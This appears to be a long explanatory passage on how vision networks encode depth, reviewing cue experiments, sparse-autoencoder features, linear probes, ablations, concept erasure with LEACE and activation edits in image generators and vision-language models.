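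This makes it plausible that the generator's features already encoded a good deal about depth before fine-tuning, but its weights may instead have been just a good starting point for learning it. The paper reports neither the number of depth examples nor results from fine-tuning a differently trained network on the same examples, so it doesn't show how much of the ability came from fine-tuning. A probe on the original generator's frozen features would test more directly what they already encoded.

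Fine-tuning has one advantage over probing, because Vision Banana's depth information clearly reaches its output. But this is true only of the fine-tuned network when someone asks it for a depth map. Testing whether the original generator relies on depth when it generates an ordinary picture of a room would require an intervention, such as ablating a depth direction while the picture is forming.

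## Which image cues carry the depth signal

A probe can show that a network's features contain information about depth, but not which cues in the photograph that information came from. Cues are properties of a picture that usually vary with distance, such as an object's size and vertical position in the image, shading, and converging lines. Each cue works only under certain conditions, so knowing which ones a network uses helps predict where it will fail.

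### Position or size?

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which cues four depth networks, including MonoDepth, used in road scenes. They pasted cars into street scenes from KITTI, a collection of photographs from a camera fixed to a car. They expected a car's position in the image and its size to matter most.

The position cue is the rule that gave the depth of a room's floor, now with the focal length included. Suppose a camera at height H above a flat road points horizontally. The line of sight to the place where another car's tyres touch the road drops by H over the distance Z. In the image, the same line drops y pixels below the horizon over the focal length f, also in pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so y/f = H/Z, and

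Z = fH/y.

The size cue has a similar formula. If a car is W wide and its image is w pixels wide, its depth is Z = fW/w.

With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the first formula becomes Z = 1080/y. Tyres 54 pixels below the horizon are 20 metres away, and tyres 18 pixels below it are 60 metres away. A car 1.75 metres wide spans 63 pixels in the image at 20 metres and 21 pixels at 60 metres. Position is a reliable cue for any object if the road is flat and the network estimates the horizon correctly. Size works on any road, but only if the network assumes the correct width for the car.

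In ordinary photographs the two cues agree, so van Dijk and de Croon separated them. They pasted cars cut from KITTI images into empty lanes of other images, in 1,862 combinations. They then changed a car's position, its size or both to match distances that increased in steps up to three times the original. The table shows the largest step applied to the car at 20 metres.

| Change to the car | Distance from position | Distance from size | What the networks estimated |
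|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up and shrinks | 60 m | 60 m | About right, except one network that overestimated |
| Moves up only | 60 m | 20 m | Roughly the distance from position |
| Shrinks only | 20 m | 60 m | No change in distance |

The networks had learned from different data (stereo pairs, video, or stereo pairs plus some measured depth), so the result doesn't depend on one kind of training. The networks also don't seem to average the cues. When a car moved up in the image without changing size, averaging in its size would have made the distance estimate too small, but three of the four networks put the car slightly too far away.

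Van Dijk and de Croon conclude that the networks ignore apparent size. This is a little too strong, because MonoDepth's estimates became more variable when size no longer agreed with position. A small car with its tyres in the original place also looks exactly like a miniature car at the original distance, so on a flat road the networks gave the right answer. The experiment shows that the networks rely on position over size when the two cues conflict, but not what they would do if a wall hid the tyres and only size remained.

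### When the camera pitches

A network that estimates distance from a car's vertical position in the image can be wrong when the camera tilts. When a driver brakes, the front of the car dips and the camera tilts down, so everything in the picture moves up. In the example, a tilt of 0.8 degrees moves the picture by about 10 pixels. The tyres of a car 30 metres ahead are then 26 pixels below the usual horizon line instead of 36. A network that kept using the usual horizon would estimate the distance as 1080/26, or about 42 metres. For a car 60 metres ahead, it would estimate 135 metres.

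The four networks corrected for part of this error. Van Dijk and de Croon first compared the true horizon in KITTI images with the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map, which they found by extending the road surface to infinite distance. The estimated horizon moved by 0.60 pixels on average for each pixel that the true horizon moved, but errors in measuring the true horizon would also lower this figure. They avoided this problem in a second test by cropping each image at different heights, which shifts the horizon by a known amount and resembles a tilt of up to two or three degrees. They reported a figure of 0.71 for MonoDepth in the preprint of their paper, and all four networks underestimated the shift.

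If MonoDepth corrected the example car's position by the same 71%, it would place the car at about 33 metres instead of 42. The experiment confirmed that estimated distances to obstacles changed with the crop, although each obstacle stayed the same distance from the horizon. The networks also underestimated how far the camera had rolled to one side.

This problem is worse for drones because their cameras fly at many heights and angles. *DAPM* (2026) describes a network for drones that receives an extra input, the depth of perfectly flat ground calculated from the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view. The network's depth estimates can differ from this input, since real ground is uneven and the measured camera angles contain errors.

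### Shadows under cars

When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into the road scenes, MonoDepth's depth maps showed mostly flat road in their place, even though a network that uses position should be able to estimate the distance to any object on the road, familiar or not. Adding a black shadow under each object was enough to make it appear in the depth map.

Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so a dark bottom edge is a good sign of an obstacle in these images. To test how much this cue matters, the experimenters varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge of a car-like shape on 60 backgrounds. With a completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the network's distance estimate was within 10%, on average, of its estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge didn't work, even though its contrast with the road was similar.

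Realistic colour mattered much less. MonoDepth's depth estimates were within 25% of the true value for 84% of pixels on ordinary KITTI images and 82% on images with false colours. When each object was filled with the average colour of its class, the figure dropped to 69%. Differences between light and dark were evidently more useful to the network than the colours themselves.

### Newer depth networks

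In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, Mortimer and Wünsche (2023) repeated the car experiment with DPT, a depth network that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Changing only a car's size still had no effect on its estimated distance. But DPT depended less on the position of the tyres than MonoDepth did, and it detected the fridge without a shadow. DPT had also trained on a larger mixture of images before KITTI, so the improvement may be due to the data rather than the transformer.

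The closest studies of more recent networks use other methods. Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues, in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, blacked out parts of 110 underwater photographs and measured how the depth maps of two versions of Depth Anything changed. The estimates for a region depended on both that region and the rest of the scene. Covering a nearer region usually affected the estimates for farther ones more than the reverse. This method shows which parts of the picture matter, but not whether that is because of their size, position or texture. Fischer and colleagues also mention the conclusion, from an experiment with cylinders of different sizes, that a recent transformer-based depth network does use relative size. The findings on MonoDepth therefore may not apply to current networks.

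In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and Li (2025) trained probes on the frozen features of 20 networks for six tasks, each based on a depth cue that people use. Newer and larger networks tended to do better. Average accuracy on these tasks accounted for 83% of the variation between networks in how well probes predicted depth on NYUv2. However, a network with better features will tend to do well on both kinds of task, so the correlation doesn't show that its depth information comes from these cues. Fine-tuning on the cue tasks improved depth estimation, which is better evidence of a connection, although the fine-tuning may have taught the networks something new.

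### A dictionary of features

To find out which cues DINOv2's own features encode, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, broke each of its feature vectors down into simpler parts. They learned a dictionary of 32,000 vectors, each with 768 numbers like the patch features themselves. A patch's feature vector h is then approximately

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is a vector in the dictionary and zᵢ, which is never negative, is its strength in that patch. Only about eight of the 32,000 strengths are above zero for any one patch. Fel and colleagues call the entries concepts, but each strength zᵢ is simply a feature in the sense used so far.

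A small network called a sparse autoencoder computes the strengths. Training adjusts this network and the dictionary together to reduce the squared difference between h and the sum. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often produce different dictionaries when retrained. Fel and colleagues therefore required each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of typical DINOv2 feature vectors from 1.4 million images. Their dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the features.

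They tied the dictionary to depth through a linear probe. In the simplest case, such a probe predicts depth as w · h plus a constant, so

w · h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(w · dᵢ).

Each dictionary feature adds its own amount to the predicted depth. If w · dᵢ is 0.5 metres and the feature has a strength of 3 in a patch, it adds 1.5 metres there. Fel and colleagues scored a feature's importance by multiplying w · dᵢ by the feature's average strength.

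This score measures a feature's average contribution, so a high score doesn't always mean the feature helps tell near from far. A feature with the same strength in every patch could score highly, but it would add the same amount everywhere and so contain no information about which surfaces are closer.

The depth probe used a smaller part of the dictionary than a probe that classified images. Its 100 most important features also resembled each other more than random features did. This is partly to be expected, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge for the classifier, because separating 1,000 categories takes more directions than predicting depth.

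### Three families of cue

Fel and colleagues then altered images to remove some cues and keep others, and recorded how the most important depth features responded. For example, one filter suppressed shadows, another smoothed surfaces while keeping the outlines of objects, and a third emphasised lines and edges. They placed the features on a two-dimensional map so that features with similar responses were close together, and found three clusters. One cluster responded to perspective cues, such as converging lines. Another depended on shadows and gradual changes in lighting, and the third on abrupt changes between fine and coarse detail, such as where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background.

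DINOv2 learned these features without depth labels, which is good evidence that training on photographs alone can produce features sensitive to several depth cues. But the choice of filters limits which families can appear. Blurring or sharpening an image doesn't change the position or size of any object, so these tests would miss features for the two cues that van Dijk and de Croon studied. Fel and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that some features respond to a mixture of cues.

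DINOv2 does encode position information. Three features in the dictionary were active across the whole data set, and they indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. A probe could use the bottom feature to predict that lower patches are nearer, as the position-only baseline does.

Names such as "shadow feature" are also somewhat tentative. Fel and colleagues' geometric analysis suggests that DINOv2's representations are only partly sums of a few separate directions, so a different method of breaking them down might produce different features.

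### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Researchers often name a dictionary feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, warned that this can be misleading, because self-attention mixes information from the whole image into every patch. One CLIP feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. When they traced the activity back through the network, it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only if there was also a frowning face. DINOv2 is also a transformer, so naming its features this way could be misleading too.

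Han and colleagues tested a method for tracing a feature's activity back to the image patches that cause it. They started with a blank image and added patches of the original image one at a time. The patches that the method ranked highest restored the feature's activity better than the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Few features in the early layers were active far from their cause, but about 14% were in layer 22. Deciding which features count is subjective, so the exact percentage matters less than the increase in later layers.

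Fel and colleagues found similar features in DINOv2. One was active nearly everywhere in a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit, and it disappeared when they masked the rabbit. A depth feature that is active on a stretch of road might depend on the road's edges converging in the distance. Naming a feature only by its active patches can miss this kind of dependence. The three cue families are less vulnerable to that mistake because the experimenters changed the image and measured the effect. Still, if a filter removes all the shadows and a feature weakens, the result doesn't show which shadow mattered.

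### Solid shapes in monkeys and in AlexNet

Image cues can also indicate a solid shape, with parts that curve and point in particular directions. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) looked for responses to such shapes in V4, an intermediate visual area of the monkey brain. Most earlier studies of V4 had used flat patterns.

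For each neuron, the experimenters began with 80 random computer-generated solids that had smooth, branching parts. They made slightly altered versions of the shapes that produced the strongest responses, then repeated the process over several generations. This let them find effective shapes without testing every possible one.

To separate solid from flat shape, they showed many of the effective shapes in four versions. Two were solids, one matte and one polished, and the others were a bright and a dark silhouette. All four had the same outline. For each neuron they took the stronger of the two solid versions and the stronger of the two flat ones, and computed

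(solid − flat) / (larger of the two),

where "solid" and "flat" are the total responses across all shapes. The index is 1 if a neuron responds only to solids, −1 if it responds only to flat shapes, and 0 if it responds equally. For responses of 20 and 10 spikes per second, for instance, it is 0.5.

The index was above 0 for 94 of the 143 neurons (66%). This count includes neurons with only a slight preference, and Srinath and colleagues summarise the result more cautiously as roughly half of V4. Some neurons also responded to particular arrangements in depth. One responded to parts that pointed up, to the right and away from the monkey.

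A shaded solid has both more apparent depth and more varied brightness than a silhouette. The experimenters therefore tested some of the solid-preferring neurons with random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns in which the shape is visible only from the difference between the two eyes' images. The average index for 11 neurons was 0.21, down from 0.37 in the main experiment but still reliably above zero. In another test, they made the shapes look like glass or chrome, and 20 of 25 neurons still responded more to their originally effective shape than to an ineffective one. These samples are small, but shading alone can't explain the results.

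Srinath and colleagues then repeated the search in AlexNet's third layer, whose units had matched the V4 neurons most closely. The average index for 376 units was 0.15, with a spread similar to V4's, although AlexNet had learned only to classify photographs. This is suggestive, but a unit that simply responds to gradual changes in brightness would also prefer a shaded solid to a silhouette. The stereogram test can't rule this out for AlexNet, which receives only one image at a time. Testing the units on shapes defined by texture instead of shading would help, as would a comparison with an untrained AlexNet.

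*Beyond Pixels* searches for such shapes more directly, by adjusting a three-dimensional mesh to maximise the response of a model of a V4 neuron. The method can also test how the response depends on pose and lighting.

### Do the cues add up to surfaces?

A network could respond to many depth cues without representing surfaces. A surface representation such as Marr's 2½-D sketch would give a wall the same slant whether the evidence came from shading or from converging lines. The features that Fel and colleagues found mostly depend on one kind of cue, and the linear probe adds their contributions together, so the probe's success doesn't show that DINOv2 combines the cues itself.

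Conflicts between cues can show how a network weighs them. Suppose position indicates a distance of 20 metres and size indicates 60. A network that gave position three quarters of the weight would estimate 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 metres. The networks in the 2019 experiment estimated the distance indicated by position. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests networks that answer questions about images, using cases where the same two cues conflict with true depth. But a network could represent surfaces and still rely on one cue whenever it is available, so such results don't settle whether networks encode three-dimensional structure.

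Part of an image can have two correct depths, as when a window shows both its glass and the room behind it. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) reports that depth networks default to one surface in such places, and that filtering the image can make some of them switch to the other without retraining. Their features might encode both surfaces, or the filter may only weaken the cues for one surface, so that the network computes a different depth from the remaining cues.

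Judging by its mistakes, MonoDepth seems to find where an object meets the road and then fill in an upright shape at that distance as far as the next edge, which is simpler than forming a full description of surfaces. When van Dijk and de Croon removed the middle of a car, the depth map still showed nearly the whole car. When they removed the bottom edge, it showed the car's two sides as separate thin objects. The fridge with a shadow appeared in the depth map only up to the gap between its doors.

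Agreement between cues would be better evidence that a network represents surfaces. An experimenter could train a probe to predict a wall's slant from pictures in which only shading indicates it, then test the probe on pictures in which only converging lines do. If the probe still worked, the features would encode slant in a common form for both cues. The stereogram test in V4 used the same logic to check whether a neuron still preferred solid shapes after a complete change of cue.

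## Removing and rewriting depth inside a network

Even if a probe could read a wall's slant equally well from shading and from converging lines, the network might not use slant to compute its output. Removing or rewriting the slant information inside the network can test this, but only if experimenters then measure the network's output, because the intervention can greatly change the probe's reading without affecting the output at all.

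### A depth direction in an image classifier

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines probes with interventions on ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify images into about 21,000 categories. Linear probes predicted the average depth of each 16-by-16-pixel patch in NYUv2's indoor photographs from the patch's features at the input (layer 0) and after each layer. Sanghavi also ran the probes on a copy of the network with random weights, a baseline that El Banani and colleagues' tables lack. The table gives the average error in metres, and its last two columns show the effects of two interventions.

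| Layer | Trained network | Random weights | Probe's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 2.33 | 0.99 |

The lowest error was 0.875 metres (0.0875 on the paper's scale), at layers 5 and 8. Even with random weights, the lowest error was about 1.07 metres, probably because position alone reveals something about depth in a room. Training on labels lowered the error by about 18%, so the classifier encodes some depth, though not very precisely. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters did slightly worse, presumably because it overfitted the 675 training images.

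Sanghavi's central claim is that the network represents depth two or three layers after outlines, for which the probe score is best at layer 5. But the depth probes at layers 5 and 8 did equally well, so their scores don't support a delay of that size. Layer 3 provides better evidence that outlines come first, because the outline probe had almost reached its best score there while the depth error was still 1.08 metres.

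### Removing the direction that the probe reads

Sanghavi then removed the direction each probe uses and ran the same probe again. The error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction changed the error by less than 1% at most layers, but raised it by 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6. Sanghavi concludes that depth is concentrated in a single direction and calls the ablation the strongest single result.

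However, this result follows from the arithmetic, whatever the network does with depth. The probe predicts w · h + b, and the removed direction is d = w/|w|. Since w · d = |w|, the probe's weighted sum becomes

w · (h − (h · d)d) = w · h − (h · d)|w| = w · h − w · h = 0.

The probe's output is then b for every patch of every image. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 2 and h = (1, 1). The probe first predicts 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The direction d is (0.6, 0.8), and removing it changes h to (0.16, −0.12). The weighted sum is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the prediction falls to 2. With h = (2, 5), the prediction would fall from 28 to 2.

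The error after the ablation is therefore the average distance between the probe's constant b and the true depths. The test images are the same at every layer, so the errors in that column of the table differ only because the probes have different constants. The increase is small at layer 6 because that probe's constant happened to be closer to typical depths, so it does not support Sanghavi's suggestion that depth may be spread over several directions there.

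Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually and found that the error rose smoothly. The prediction would change smoothly for any direction w, memorised or not, because removing a fraction α of the component along w makes the prediction (1 − α)(w · h) + b. In the example, removing half of the component gives 5.5, midway between 9 and 2. The smooth rise therefore doesn't support the preprint's argument against circularity, which is that removing an arbitrary, memorised direction would have produced erratic changes.

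For a least-squares probe, one can even calculate the curve on the training data. If r is the true depth minus the prediction, the partial removal changes it to r + α(w · h). Least-squares fitting ensures that r · h averages to zero, so the cross term disappears and

mean squared error = mean(r²) + α² mean((w · h)²).

This rises smoothly even if the probe was fitted to random labels.

The random-direction control doesn't solve the problem, because a random direction barely overlaps with w. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. Removing a random direction u changes the prediction by (h · u)(w · u), and both factors are usually small compared with the lengths of h and w. A probe for something useless to the network would therefore pass this control too.

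The problem is clearest at layer 12, the last layer. This kind of classifier computes its label from the class token alone, so the patch features after that layer can't affect the label. Removing the probe's direction from them still raised the probe's error by 135%. Sanghavi concedes in the paper's limitations that the ablation shows only how much the probe depends on this direction, not "that the model uses depth for classification", and that a fully causal claim would have to involve the classifier's output.

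### Copying depth from one image to another

In a second experiment, Sanghavi used a method called activation patching on 20 pairs of images with very different depths. For each pair, Sanghavi took the component along the probe's direction from one image's features at one layer, put it into the other image's features at that layer, and let the network continue. Probes at later layers then measured how far the predicted depth had moved towards that of the first image, where 1 means all the way. An edit at layer 8 had an effect of 0.76 one layer later and 0.18 at layer 12. An edit at layer 1 had an effect of only 0.12 one layer later.

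Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes depth from the rest of the features, but the effect could also shrink because the probes at different layers read different directions. Suppose two numbers in the feature vector both equal the depth, so that a patch 2 metres away has (2, 2) and one 6 metres away has (6, 6). The probe at layer 8 reads only the first number, so patching changes (2, 2) to (6, 2). If layer 9 passes both numbers on unchanged and its probe averages them, the prediction is 4 metres. The measured effect is then 0.5, although layer 9 has recomputed nothing. Measuring the angles between the probes' directions would help show how much of the decline is due to this difference.

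The same example shows why the ablation can't establish that depth lies along a single direction. Removing the first number would make the layer-8 probe fail, but the second number would still equal the depth, and a new probe would find it.

### Erasing what any linear probe could find

A better test is therefore to train a new probe after the removal. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out how to edit features so that no new linear probe can predict the removed property better than a constant guess. They proved that this happens exactly when the property has zero covariance with every feature. They mainly considered categorical properties, but the result also applies to depth under squared error.

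For depth, the proof takes one line. Let x be the features and z the depth, both measured relative to their averages, and let c be the vector of covariances between each feature and depth. A probe that predicts w · x has a mean squared error of

Var(z) − 2(w · c) + mean((w · x)²).

If c is zero, the middle term vanishes, so no choice of w can bring the error below Var(z), the error of always guessing the average.

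The edit therefore has to cancel c, which usually points in a different direction from w. Suppose depth and brightness are unrelated and vary equally, and that the first feature is depth plus brightness while the second is brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second feature from the first, so w = (1, −1). But only the first feature varies with depth, so c points along (1, 0). A patch with depth 3 above average and brightness 1 above average has the features (4, 1). Removing the probe's direction changes them to (2.5, 2.5). Each feature is now brightness plus half the depth, and a new linear probe could still account for 20% of the variation in depth.

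For a single property such as depth, the LEACE method comes down to replacing x with

x − c(w · x)/(w · c),

where w is the least-squares probe. The probe measures how much depth the features contain, and the edit subtracts that amount along c. In the example, (4, 1) becomes (1, 1), which contains only the brightness. Setting the first feature to zero would also have removed the depth, but it would have changed the features more. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit of this general form achieves the same result with a smaller average change.

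According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, once the features are rescaled to vary equally in all directions. The same is true of depth, because it is also a single number. The paper adds that after such an edit, a linear score can't reduce the average error but may still rank cases better than chance.

A more serious limitation is that networks are not linear. If depths are spread symmetrically around their average, a feature equal to z² has no covariance with z, so LEACE would not remove it. The feature still indicates how far a surface is from the average depth, and later layers might use it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that removing all such information without damaging the features is generally infeasible. A network that works normally after a linear erasure may therefore still be using nonlinearly encoded depth.

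### Measuring the network's own output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties such as part of speech from the features of BERT, a language network, and measured how well it could still do its normal task of predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

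The table shows four of the six properties, with all the words visible to BERT. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words, no removal | Words, property removed | Words, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

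A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions worse. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them badly, much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how important the property was for predicting words, although six is a small sample.

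The method breaks down when it has to remove nearly all of a network's directions. For grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 at random was almost as damaging. The result for phrases applies only to the last layer before the word prediction, and Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

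Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE. The older method removed 360 directions at each layer without completely erasing part of speech, while LEACE removed only 17. The older method damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Much of the older method's damage in the middle layers therefore probably came from removing other information, and an experiment that removes depth could have the same problem.

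Later layers can also restore what the experimenters removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes trained on the layers after it were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than normal. Belrose and colleagues therefore also developed a procedure that erases a property at every layer in turn. In language networks with 160 million to 30 billion parameters, erasing part-of-speech information this way greatly increased prediction error, while erasing random directions had little effect in most of them.

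These methods could answer many of the questions that Sanghavi's experiments left open. One could test whether ViT-B/16 recomputes depth by erasing it at layer 8 and training a new probe on layer 9. If the new probe could still predict depth, layer 9 must have recomputed it from other cues or turned a nonlinear trace of it into a linear one. One could also test whether the classifier uses depth by erasing it at every layer and counting how many images get a different label. Because almost any edit will change some labels, erasing another property, such as brightness, would be a useful control in addition to erasing random directions.

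### Editing depth in an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg had already changed a vision network's output by editing depth inside the network three years earlier, in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023). They studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, which never received depth maps in training. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, 15 in this experiment. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network turns into pixels at the end.

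Chen and colleagues generated pictures, estimated their depth with MiDaS, and trained linear probes to predict these estimates from the generator's features. On the 371 test pictures, the average error after the last generation step was 0.47, in MiDaS's relative units. Probes trained on a copy of the generator with random weights all had errors of at least 0.95. The error was already down to 0.53 after the fifth step, when the unfinished picture still looks like noise to a person. For one picture of a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout at step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the unfinished picture until step 11.

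The experimenters then tried to move the scene in each test picture. They shifted its depth map by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide, and restarted the generator from the same noise and text. During the first three steps, they adjusted the features in every self-attention layer until the probe predicted the shifted map, then let the generator continue. Over 1,855 such edits, the median difference between the new picture's depth map and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited pictures.

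This is much better evidence than an ablation that the same probe both chooses and scores. The probe determined the edit, but MiDaS measured the finished picture without access to the generator's features. The experiment therefore shows that features related to depth affect what Stable Diffusion draws, which neither probing nor fine-tuning an image generator can show. (Researchers have made similar edits to the viewing direction in PixArt-α, another image generator.)

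However, the edits may have changed more than depth. A shifted depth map also contains the shifted outlines of the objects, so an edit that moved whole objects across the picture would score well even if it had little to do with distance. The adjustment procedure also rescales the change to each feature separately, so the edits were not confined to the direction the probe uses. Finally, the edits were compared with no edit, and a stricter control would be an edit of the same size aimed at an unrelated property.

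In a more direct test of distance, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and moved it farther and farther away. The generator drew another object in the right place, and in some examples the more distant object became blurred, as in a photograph with shallow focus. In another example it became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk it in the target map to match perspective. They had to prepare these maps by hand, so there are only a few examples and no overall score.

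### Writing depth back when the cues mislead

Vision-language models allow a more precise test because they answer questions about images in words, and each answer is either right or wrong. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen asked these models which of two objects was closer to the camera. They rendered 500 scenes for each of several conditions. In the consistent scenes, the closer object was larger and lower in the picture, as it usually is in photographs. The closer object was smaller in the size-conflict scenes and higher in the height-conflict scenes.

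Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, answered correctly for 94.4% of the consistent scenes but only 50.2% of the size conflicts and 42.8% of the height conflicts. Height misled eight of the 11 models tested more than size did, much as van Dijk and de Croon's depth networks relied on position over size. Height was also the more reliable cue in the real photographs that Zou and Marttinen collected. The lower object was closer in 76% of the pairs that differed clearly in height, while the larger object was closer in 58% of the pairs that differed clearly in size.

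The models' features nevertheless contained the right answer. Zou and Marttinen averaged the features of the patches covering each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe to predict from the difference which object was closer, using scenes in which size and height were unrelated to depth. The reading along the probe's direction was correct for 99% of the height conflicts. Accuracy fell to 63% when they replaced the picture with plain grey and to 49% when they replaced it with a picture of a different scene, so the reading depends on the image. But it may depend on simpler cues than surfaces. The rendered rooms contained fog and a light at the camera, so nearer objects may have had more contrast or been brighter.

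To test whether this information could influence the answer, they strengthened it. Let v be the probe's direction, with length 1, and let z = v · (c_A − c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average features of the two objects. A positive z means that object A appears closer. They added a multiple of v to every patch of one object and subtracted it from every patch of the other:

A: h + αm · sign(z) · v

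B: h − αm · sign(z) · v

Here m is the average length of the feature vectors at that layer, α sets the strength of the edit, and sign(z) is 1 or −1. The edit increases the size of z by 2αm without changing its sign, so it reinforces the order the probe predicts from the features, even when that order is wrong. It doesn't use the scene's true depth. Zou and Marttinen chose the layer and strength using separate development data. After the edit, the rest of the network runs normally.

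The table compares this "write-back" with several alternatives for Qwen3-VL-8B. The photographs show real indoor scenes with measured depth, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Condition | Rendered, consistent | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, height conflict | Photos, consistent | Photos, size conflict | Photos, height conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
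| Prompt warns against the cues | 91.0 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 87.9 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Predicted depth map supplied | 88.8 | 48.6 | 51.8 | 87.9 | 76.1 | 72.2 |
| Random direction | 94.6 | 51.6 | 41.5 | 87.7 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Edit where the answer forms | 89.8 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Write-back at the objects | 99.6 | 90.8 | 71.4 | 87.9 | 78.9 | 80.6 |

In the rendered scenes, write-back had a far larger effect than the alternatives. The random-direction control is more informative here than in Sanghavi's ablation because the outcome is the model's own answer. A random edit of the same size could have changed that answer, for instance by disrupting the later layers, but it made almost no difference. Reversing the write-back direction had the opposite effect. Using the difference between the average features of "A closer" and "B closer" cases as the direction also worked, but less well,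 with 66.6% for size conflicts and 57.4% for height conflicts.

These results show that Qwen3-VL-8B's answers respond to changes along v at the two objects, but not how much the answers depend on v at its natural strength. The edit is large. In the rendered scenes, where α = 1, it adds a vector as long as a typical feature vector to each patch. The model's answers in those scenes varied only weakly with z before the edit, so it may have been making little use of this signal. Its unedited answers followed z more closely in the photographs. Erasing depth from the two objects and counting the new errors would measure how much the model normally relies on it.

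The probe also contributes knowledge that the model may lack, because it learned from labelled examples which direction means "closer". It then converted a possibly faint signal into a strong one with the right sign. The edit would presumably have worked just as well if an external depth sensor had supplied the sign. The accuracy after write-back therefore depends both on how well the probe reads depth and on how sensitive the model is to the edit.

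The gains in photographs were small. With write-back, Qwen3-VL-8B gained a net three correct answers in 209 size conflicts and eight in 144 height conflicts, but lost a net four in 305 consistent cases. Most of its new mistakes in the consistent cases occurred because the probe's estimate of the order was wrong and the edit reinforced the error. On CV-Bench, an existing test of depth judgments, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 93.5%.

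Other models also responded very differently. On rendered height conflicts, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 47.0% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B but only from 34.0% to 37.6% for Gemma-4-12B. On photographs with a size conflict, Gemma-4-12B dropped from 60.3% to 52.6%, even though the reading along v was correct in 83% of those cases. Most of its new mistakes on consistent photographs came when the probe read the order correctly. A linear probe can therefore read depth from a direction that is of little use for correcting the model's answers.

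### Counts that reach the language model

Vision-language models also fail to use other information about three-dimensional objects. In October 2026, researchers reported tests with objects made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes, each object shown from two opposite sides. People counted the cubes of every colour correctly for 93.3% of the objects. The best of 16 models did so for 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B for 3.0%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.4% when the same cubes appeared as separate flat tiles, so part of the difficulty came from the three-dimensional presentation.

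The researchers then probed 14 frozen visual encoders, which turn images into features. These included DINOv2, CLIP and the encoders of the open models they had tested. Linear probes on features averaged over the whole image estimated the total number of cubes fairly well, but they recovered all the colours' counts together at most 3.5% of the time. This seemed to suggest that the encoders discard the necessary detail.

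But those probes had only about 80 objects to train on in each round. With 800 training objects and a probe that could use individual patches, the success rate was 61.7% for Qwen3.5-27B's encoder and 65.0% for the features that its language network receives. The rate was still rising with more training objects, from 28.0% with 200 to 49.7% with 400. A low probe score may therefore mean only that the probe had too little data or the wrong form. The same caution applies to low depth scores such as CLIP's.

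This more powerful probe may have done some of the counting itself. For example, the encoder could have recorded the colour at each position, and the probe could have matched the patches that showed the same cube in the two views. So the 65% result shows that the features contain enough information for the counts, but not that the encoder has already computed them.

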